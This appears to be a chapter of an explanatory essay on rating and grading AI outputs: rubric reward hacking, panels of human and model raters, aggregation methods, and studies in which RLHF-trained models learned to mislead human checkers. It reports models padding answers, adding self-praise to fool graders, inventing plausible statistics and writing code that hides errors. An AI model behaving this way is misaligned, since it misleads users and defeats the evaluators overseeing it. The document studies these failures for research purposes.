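The gamed answer opens by cheerfully saying that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people with a sore knee. It then has two pages on ice packs, exercises and other painkillers. The ninth paragraph mentions warfarin and bleeding, and the last suggests asking a pharmacist "if you have any questions". This answer gets full marks, and many readers would take the ibuprofen.

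Early in training, only some of the model's answers mention bleeding. Training reinforces those answers, so scores and quality rise together. Once every answer mentions bleeding, that criterion no longer affects which answers score higher, even though it carries the most points. The lists and the tone still vary, so training now adds lists and warmth. The rubric doesn't penalize the length or the opening sentence.

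*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why easy criteria win. If an answer meets criterion i with probability p_i, and that criterion has weight w_i, then

expected score = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i

Raising any p_i by 0.1 adds 0.1 × w_i / Σ w_i to the score, whether meeting that criterion requires clinical reasoning or just one stock sentence. The researchers checked this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

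### What happened in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics of this kind. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length wasn't the whole problem.

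Two model graders that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. But both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's answers on creative and other writing tasks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between gaming the grader and gaming the rubric. A model games the grader when it gets credit for criteria it hasn't met, for instance by meeting only half of a two-part criterion. To measure this, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share where three stronger models all rejected that credit. With the cheap grader GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

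A model trained with a better grader can still game the rubric itself. The three stronger models preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of medical questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% checked that claims were true or that something was absent. It is far easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could go wrong. The verdicts without the rubric also came from models, so they may partly reflect a bias against long answers.

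Ordinary training runs make it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known weakness in the grader, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. Models learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478 of training. They tended to learn this sooner when the rewarded feature happened to appear more often in good answers. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without it and 42.8 before training. The self-praise weakness had already appeared in earlier work on rubric training, where models learned to add sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader.

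### Rubrics that reward made-up answers

Developers often have a model write the rubrics, because training needs thousands of them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied documents can't answer, so an honest answer has to say so. One question requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no chance. Claude Opus, asked to write whatever would score highest, answered 0.0% and got 100 out of 100. An honest answer, which said the documents give no basis for a number, got 36.

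Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. For each question, the researchers had prepared a list of what an honest answer may and may not claim. They counted a rubric as exploited if Opus's answer broke these rules but scored at least as high as an honest answer. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of exploited rubrics, at 8%, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 26%.

On 45 especially hard questions, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the prepared lists were never exploited. Good rubrics for such questions therefore seem possible, although the test favored those rubrics because the same lists determined which answers counted as dishonest. Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%, but smaller drops for two other models could be chance.

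Qin and colleagues warn that all these rates depend on which model checks the answers. For one set of 45 answers, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked them, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus could also read each rubric before answering, whereas a model in training receives only its scores and would probably take longer to find the same weaknesses.

### Penalties and hidden criteria

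A developer can make padding less effective by changing how the points add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Padding that meets one more criterion therefore adds little unless the answer is likely to meet the group's other criteria. Suppose a group has three criteria and an answer has a 20% chance of meeting each of the first two. Meeting the third then adds an average of only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the group's points, compared with 81% if each chance is 90%.

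This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the score on the case-specific ones. But the untrained model had scored 54.1, so the change recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in training. It also risks failing good work over a single doubtful point, a problem also seen in Asgari and colleagues' security reports. There, allowing one unmet criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

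Another approach is to make the target less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, first trained a model in the ordinary way. The training grader's score for its medical answers climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31% and then declined. Strictness alone could explain the stronger grader's lower scores, but not their decline while the training grader's scores rose. The team then ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Late in training, this raised the stronger grader's scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it; in science, the largest model's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

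### Changing the criteria

Since authors can't foresee every fault, some developers add criteria during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a model compare answers from the current and earlier versions of the model in training, and turn the differences into new criteria. They measured how often the trained model's answers won on AlpacaEval. The second column adjusts for length:

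| Trained on | Wins | Wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (the starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| A model's overall score | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same rubrics plus criteria from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The added criteria helped on both measures, but the adjusted gain was much smaller, which suggests that a good part of the improvement from every method came from longer answers. Criteria drawn from comparisons did better than criteria drawn from single answers (48.1% of wins), perhaps because a difference between two answers is easier to notice than a fault in one.

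*RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that every answer already meets, like the bleeding criterion late in the warfarin example. The new criteria are based on differences between the current answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

People also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched people grade model outputs and found that they needed criteria to grade but discovered those criteria through grading. The researchers called the resulting changes "criteria drift". One participant gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

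*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and lay people, but raises the question of how far these were improvements and how far they were reactions to the particular outputs people had seen. A pharmacist who reads ten overlong answers may add a criterion about brevity that matters little for the next hundred. Even so, the finding is a reason against finalizing a rubric before anyone has seen the answers, especially if training will keep producing new kinds of answer.

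Leaving the revisions to a model is risky. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude models review a good handwritten rubric, the models added requirements that weren't part of the task, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, the models deleted a criterion as too vague. It was the one that caught omissions nobody had planned for, and the share of those caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

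The remedy was to test each proposed revision on a few dozen reports with known verdicts, and to protect criteria that had been learned from such verdicts. With both safeguards, quality stayed within five points of its starting level in nine of ten series of revisions that would otherwise have gone wrong. The method also worked on answers labeled by people, who only needed to mark each one pass or fail, so a developer could get a lot of protection from a modest number of human spot checks.

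### Overall preferences can be gamed too

Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that scores that rise, peak and then fall are not unique to rubrics. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same pattern with reward models. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a likely example from a real product. In the AlpacaEval results, training on a model's overall score raised the win rate by 12 points but slightly lowered the length-adjusted win rate. Human-written rubrics did a little better on both measures.

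An overall judgment can make a rubric harder to game. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the grader read all the medical criteria and give one score recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the same criteria, without the added failure clauses, recovered about a third of it. A grader that reads the whole answer can mark it down for a dangerous opening sentence that no criterion mentions.

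None of these studies trained one model on rubrics and another on human preferences to see which was gamed sooner, so we can't say which is safer to train on. But rubrics make gaming easier to diagnose, because a developer can see which criteria the extra points came from.

Whether developers train on human ratings or fixed rules, they also need a judgment that they keep out of training. Most of these studies found the problem only because they had one, such as the physicians' criteria or a stronger grader. Reviews by METR's maintainers could serve this purpose for code. But if a developer rewarded models for the maintainers' approval, training would favor flaws the maintainers often overlook, and their approval would gradually become a worse guide to the code's quality.

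## How much does it help to pool several raters?

A developer who doubts a single rater can ask several people to judge the same answer, then average their scores or take a majority vote. Pooling can make judgments much more accurate, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The gain depends on whether the raters make different mistakes.

### What averaging removes

The average of k independent ratings has an expected squared error of bias² + noise²/k. For the five people who scored answer A about 4 points too high, averaging lowers this error only from 16.8 to 16.2, and averaging a thousand such ratings would still leave an error of 16.0. For the scattered group, which had no bias, averaging five ratings lowers the error from 4.4 to 0.9.

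Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 for how quickly pooling raises reliability. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores over many answers, the average of k raters has reliability

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If each rater's scores are scaled to have variance 1, a share r of that variance is common to all raters and the remaining 1 − r is individual noise. Averaging k raters' scores leaves the common variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by k, so the common share becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula. With r = 0.3, two raters reach 0.46, five reach 0.68, nine reach 0.79 and ten reach 0.81. A developer therefore needs ten raters for a reliability of 0.8 and 21 for 0.9.

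The formula counts everything the raters have in common as signal. If they all overrate warm answers, that shared bias contributes to r, and a panel with a reliability of 0.81 may be measuring warmth very consistently.

The value of r also depends on which answers the raters see. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) applied the same algebra to checklist items. A model grader's verdicts had a reliability of 0.522, and error-free verdicts had 0.523. In simulations, a grader with a fixed error rate of 4.7% had a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed. For raters, halving the variance of the true differences between answers would lower r from 0.3 to 0.18, and reaching 0.8 would take 19 raters instead of ten.

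### When the majority is right

For a choice between two answers, the matching result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the conditions. If every voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. For an odd number of raters n, each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

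Σ C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over every m above n/2

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters out of n.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Two times in three | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 45% of the time | 37% | 16% |

In the second row, pooling makes the verdict less accurate. A rater's average accuracy can hide questions where this happens. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest, which are deceptive. Their average accuracy is 67%, about the same as in the table's first row. But a majority of 11 is right on 97% of the ordinary questions and only 15% of the deceptive ones. That is 80% overall, compared with 88% if raters were equally accurate on every question. A much larger panel would still get about 80%, because it would be right on nearly all the ordinary questions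 and wrong on nearly all the deceptive ones.

The warfarin question may well be deceptive for people without medical training. If most of them prefer the warm answer, adding a hundred more will only make the wrong verdict more certain, so paying one pharmacist would be a better use of the money.

### How many independent raters does a panel contain?

Raters who learned the same things, or who fall for the same tricks, also make some of the same mistakes. Mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two raters' marks. If a single rater's marks have variance v, the average of n raters' marks has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent raters would have v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

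n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters. As more raters are added, this effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation, or about 3.3 in this case. Going from ten raters to a hundred adds less than 0.6 to the effective number.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number summarizes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that when only a small group of graders shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as majority verdicts get worse.

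### Panels of model graders

Model graders are cheap enough to use in large panels, so several teams have measured how independent they are. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about sentence meaning and on choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 grader configurations to check product data for online shops. Hossain and colleagues compared ten graders (five small open models, each with two prompts) to a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

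| Panel | Graders | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence meaning (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Pooling models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but in Kohli's main test the gap was only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and that graders tend to favor models similar to themselves.

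Kohli also compared the panel's accuracy with what nine independent graders of the same quality would achieve. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI it is to pick the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
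| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best grader, and developers often don't have one. The average grader on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a grader picked at random. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual grader. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model grades best, but its unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they would be if the graders were independent. On MNLI, Kohli's nine graders were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

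The answer keys for the first three tests came from the majority vote of 100 people, and some items are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent raters.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, about twice the figure for the models. This comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the same group supplied both the verdicts and the answer key, so a mistake that most of them shared isn't counted as an error.

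In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best model's 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading and small models were barely correlated (0.07), so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of raters, from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, however, this panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The mixed panel did better on a safety dataset where the leading models were much less accurate, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

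Model graders may also judge behavior in much the same way as the models they grade. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models describe their own behavior, then had 151 people and three model graders rate it. The model graders' ratings of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings. This is one result from 25 models and could be due to chance.

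### Weighting raters without an answer key

A developer can try to discount bad raters instead of counting every rater equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar ratings for each pair of answers and dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, which raised kappa to 0.84. But this carries the same risk as removing raters who disagree with the others.

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a more principled method in 1979, which estimates each rater's accuracy from the votes alone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each choose the better answer in 100 pairs. All three agree on 60 pairs. Ana is the odd one out on 5, Ben on 10 and Carla on 25. A simple version of the method works like this:

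1. Treat the majority vote as a provisional answer key.
2. Score each rater against it. This gives Ana 95%, Ben 90% and Carla 75%.
3. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each verdict is to be right. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds in her favor are 0.95/0.05 divided by (0.90/0.10 × 0.75/0.25), which is 19 to 27, or a 41% chance.
4. Score the raters again, counting each uncertain verdict by its probability, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

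The accuracies settle at about 98% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 71% for Carla. Ana now has a 79% chance of being right when she disagrees with both others, so the method uses her verdict instead of the majority's on those five pairs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the full method, which replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of how often they give each verdict for each true label. The table distinguishes a rater who misses dangerous answers from one who raises false alarms.

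The method can do this because independent raters with accuracies p and q agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. Ana and Ben agree on 85 pairs, Ana and Carla on 70, and Ben and Carla on 65. Only one set of accuracies above 50% produces all three figures, but accuracies of 2%, 14% and 29% would also produce them, with every label reversed. The two sets can't be told apart from the votes alone, so *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the one that sides with the majority. If most raters are wrong more often than right, the method will reverse the labels with high confidence.

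The method also fails when raters share errors. Suppose Ben and Carla paste every pair into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while Ana works alone and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Carla always agree, and each agrees with Ana on 66% of pairs. If the three were independent, these rates could only mean that Ben and Carla are always right and Ana is right 66% of the time. The method therefore adopts the chatbot's verdict on every pair and is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for Ana alone.

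In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene weighting scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Its best result was a gain of 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. Weighting graders by their accuracy against the answer key hardly helped either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between graders, because graders often share training data and prompts. This can keep a developer from counting the same mistake several times, but it can't produce the correct verdict if no grader gave it.

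*AGORA* (2026) also points out that Dawid and Skene's method sorts answers into classes, so its model is wrong when quality varies by degree. More answers don't fully correct this, and a plain average may be better in that case.

### Two panels in practice

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would notice that something was missing. The same four models then graded the replies, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of them. The table shows each method's agreement with the clinicians, measured by kappa:

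| Verdict | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Pooling did not generally improve agreement. Single graders' agreement averaged 0.38 with the stricter clinician and 0.39 with the more lenient one, about the same as when three approvals were required. Requiring all four approvals worked well only against the stricter clinician, probably because it offset the graders' shared leniency. They approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while this clinician approved only 52%. With only 50 replies, all these differences are uncertain. Even when all four graders approved a reply, the stricter clinician agreed only 74%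 of the time.

The graders at MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, had the opposite problem of raising too many alarms. A second model did not confirm 94% of 140,000 failures they had flagged. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes the company made. It ran many of its graders up to five times and raised an alarm only if every run found a failure. It also chose the best model for each grader and softened the rubrics. On 2,482 test cases, alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. The graders still caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check.

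The panels here were repeated runs of one model, so they could remove only that model's randomness. If a false alarm occurs at random in 10% of runs, it will occur in three runs in a row 0.1% of the time, but a misreading that the model makes every time will remain however many runs are added. The other two changes clearly mattered as well, because the grader that looks for language too advanced for the students runs only once, and it went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

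Requiring unanimity also means missing more real failures. If each run catches a real but subtle failure 90% of the time, all three runs will catch it only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their graders help staff decide what to fix, but they say the rule would be wrong for moderating live conversations.

An average can similarly hide a danger. *aipsy-judge* (2026) warns about this in mental health, where one grader may be blind to severe failures. If two graders rate a reply's danger at 9 out of 10 and a third rates it at 1, the average is a moderate 6.3. The median would be 9, but it would also miss the danger if two of the three graders were blind to it.

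### More raters or more answers?

A developer with money for 1,000 ratings can have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or ten people rate each of 100. Suppose the goal is to estimate a model's average quality. Let a be the variance in true quality between answers, e the variance of rater noise, K the number of raters per answer and B the total number of ratings. The variance of the estimated average is

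(K·a + e) / B

For a fixed total number of ratings, the standard error is lowest when K is 1. With a = 0.3 and e = 0.7, as in the earlier example, it is 0.032 with one rater per answer and 0.061 with ten. Adding answers reduces both the noise in the ratings and the error due to which questions the developer picked, while adding raters reduces only the noise.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to translated passages. They recommend rating each translation once, because rankings of translation systems were more likely to hold up in a repeat study than if half as many translations had two ratings each. *Don't Label Twice* proves a similar result for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories). Riley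 and colleagues also advise having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document, so that no system benefits from a lenient rater.

Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. This is partly because they want to measure the range of opinion, for example to distinguish a comment that 55% of people find toxic from one that 95% do. For checking whether a model matches the majority verdict, they too recommend more items. The simulations behind their advice, in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), found that about 1,000 ratings in total were enough on every dataset for at least one measure. That may be optimistic, because *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that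 accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per conversation in one safety dataset from 40 to 100.

Close comparisons need many judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that it takes about 731 to show that a model that wins 56% of the time is really better. Ten votes on each of 73 pairs can't replace judgments on 731 different pairs, because votes on the same pair aren't independent. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs, each with ten graders' votes. In one category, counting all 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

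For training data, whether to pool several ratings per example or label more examples depends on how noisy the labels are. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, 3,000 ratings can provide 3,000 labels with 20% errors or, by majority of three, 1,000 labels with about 10% errors. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) reports that, in experiments with poker hands and images of digits, labeling the same examples again became more valuable as noise increased. A developer could have most pairs rated once and save the extra ratings for pairs that raters find hard, if the extra raters are likely to know something the first one didn't.

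## What happens when the answer is beyond the rater's expertise?

Someone without medical training can say which of the two warfarin answers reads better, but not which is safe. A developer can solve that problem by paying a pharmacist. But models also write proofs, programs and research plans that even specialists can't check in the time they have. Specialists then choose as a layperson would, by visible qualities such as fluency, detail and confidence, and their choices look like any others in the data.

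Suppose raters compare pairs that each contain one right answer and one wrong one. They recognize the error in a share d of the pairs. In the others they pick the more convincing answer, which is the right one in a share c of cases. Their accuracy is then

d + (1 − d) × c

| Share of errors recognized | Right answer more convincing half the time (c = 0.5) | Wrong answer usually more convincing (c = 0.3) |
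|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 72% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% |

A lack of expertise alone only moves raters' accuracy towards chance. Their accuracy falls below chance when wrong answers are also more convincing than right ones. Training on raters' choices could make wrong answers more convincing, because it rewards an answer for being convincing whether or not it is right.

### Did training teach models to mislead people?

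*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

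The researchers trained small models with three rewards. For reading, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and another had learned general preferences from votes on Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated how the students tested programs, since they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

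| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the models were right about as often as before. In the first column, raters were right only 41.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. If independent raters were each this accurate on every question, a majority vote of 11 would be right only 28% of the time.

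The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. The answers had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained one often cited something irrelevant or argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained one stayed consistent and invented plausible statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests the students wrote. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, but the error in the untrained model's program was easier to find.

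When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being right, it improved at the task, and people mistook its remaining errors for correct answers far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they ran the study's code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they investigated why.

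They found that the code cut each story to about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model in training therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the model in training could only learn how to sound right.

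Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had slipped from about 52% to 50%.

They also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains the improvement in accuracy. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text, which this result does not support.

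Their repair also covers only one of the three columns in the table. They did not re-run the task-specific reward, which produced the widely quoted 24.1-point increase, though its reward model had the same blind spot. They also did not repeat any of the work with human raters or re-run the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

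Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional, meant to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They said they never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies often cut long texts. The point about time is partly fair, since 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read and the raters had three. But in three minutes a rater can at least look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the story. Wen and colleagues also never mentioned in the paper that the text was missing, and they presented the training as a standard setup.

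The human results still hold, because they don't depend on why the models wrote what they did. People who had the passage, or could run the program, accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The study therefore shows that training a model to convince a judge who can't check the facts can produce answers that also fool people who can check some of them. The reading result no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is better evidence, since most of the problems were complete and the reward at least required a program to pass two tests, but the experiment needs to be repeated without the length limits. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and note that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behavior in real products.

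### Research ideas before and after the work

Research experts often judge proposals before anyone knows whether they will work. Unlike most ratings of model answers, these judgments can later be checked against the results.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with ideas for research on language models that experts had already scored. People had written 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The team randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10, and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after:

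| | People's ideas, before and after | AI's ideas, before and after | Correlation, people's ideas | Correlation, AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Before anyone carried out the projects, the expert reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be clearly more effective than people's. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower on every measure, although there were so few projects that this reversal could be chance. The AI's scores also fell more than people's did, and that difference is statistically significant. Noise in the ratings can't explain it, because noise would affect both groups alike. The early reviewers seem to have shared a bias towards something in the AI's proposals.

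The reviewers' comments suggest that they often assumed a method would work and then judged how exciting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Some AI proposals also included impressive plans, such as having native speakers of several languages rate the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. They did this for six of the AI's ideas and none of the people's, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

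These low correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in both sets of scores pulls the figures towards zero. The outcome measure is also a set of reviewers' opinions, though better informed ones. The study therefore can't show that early scores are worthless, only that they gave one kind of author a large advantage that did not last.

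Low agreement between experts is consistent with this. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.047 for individual reviewers in its panel of 48 management experts, and an average of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies.

### Can models predict results better than experts?

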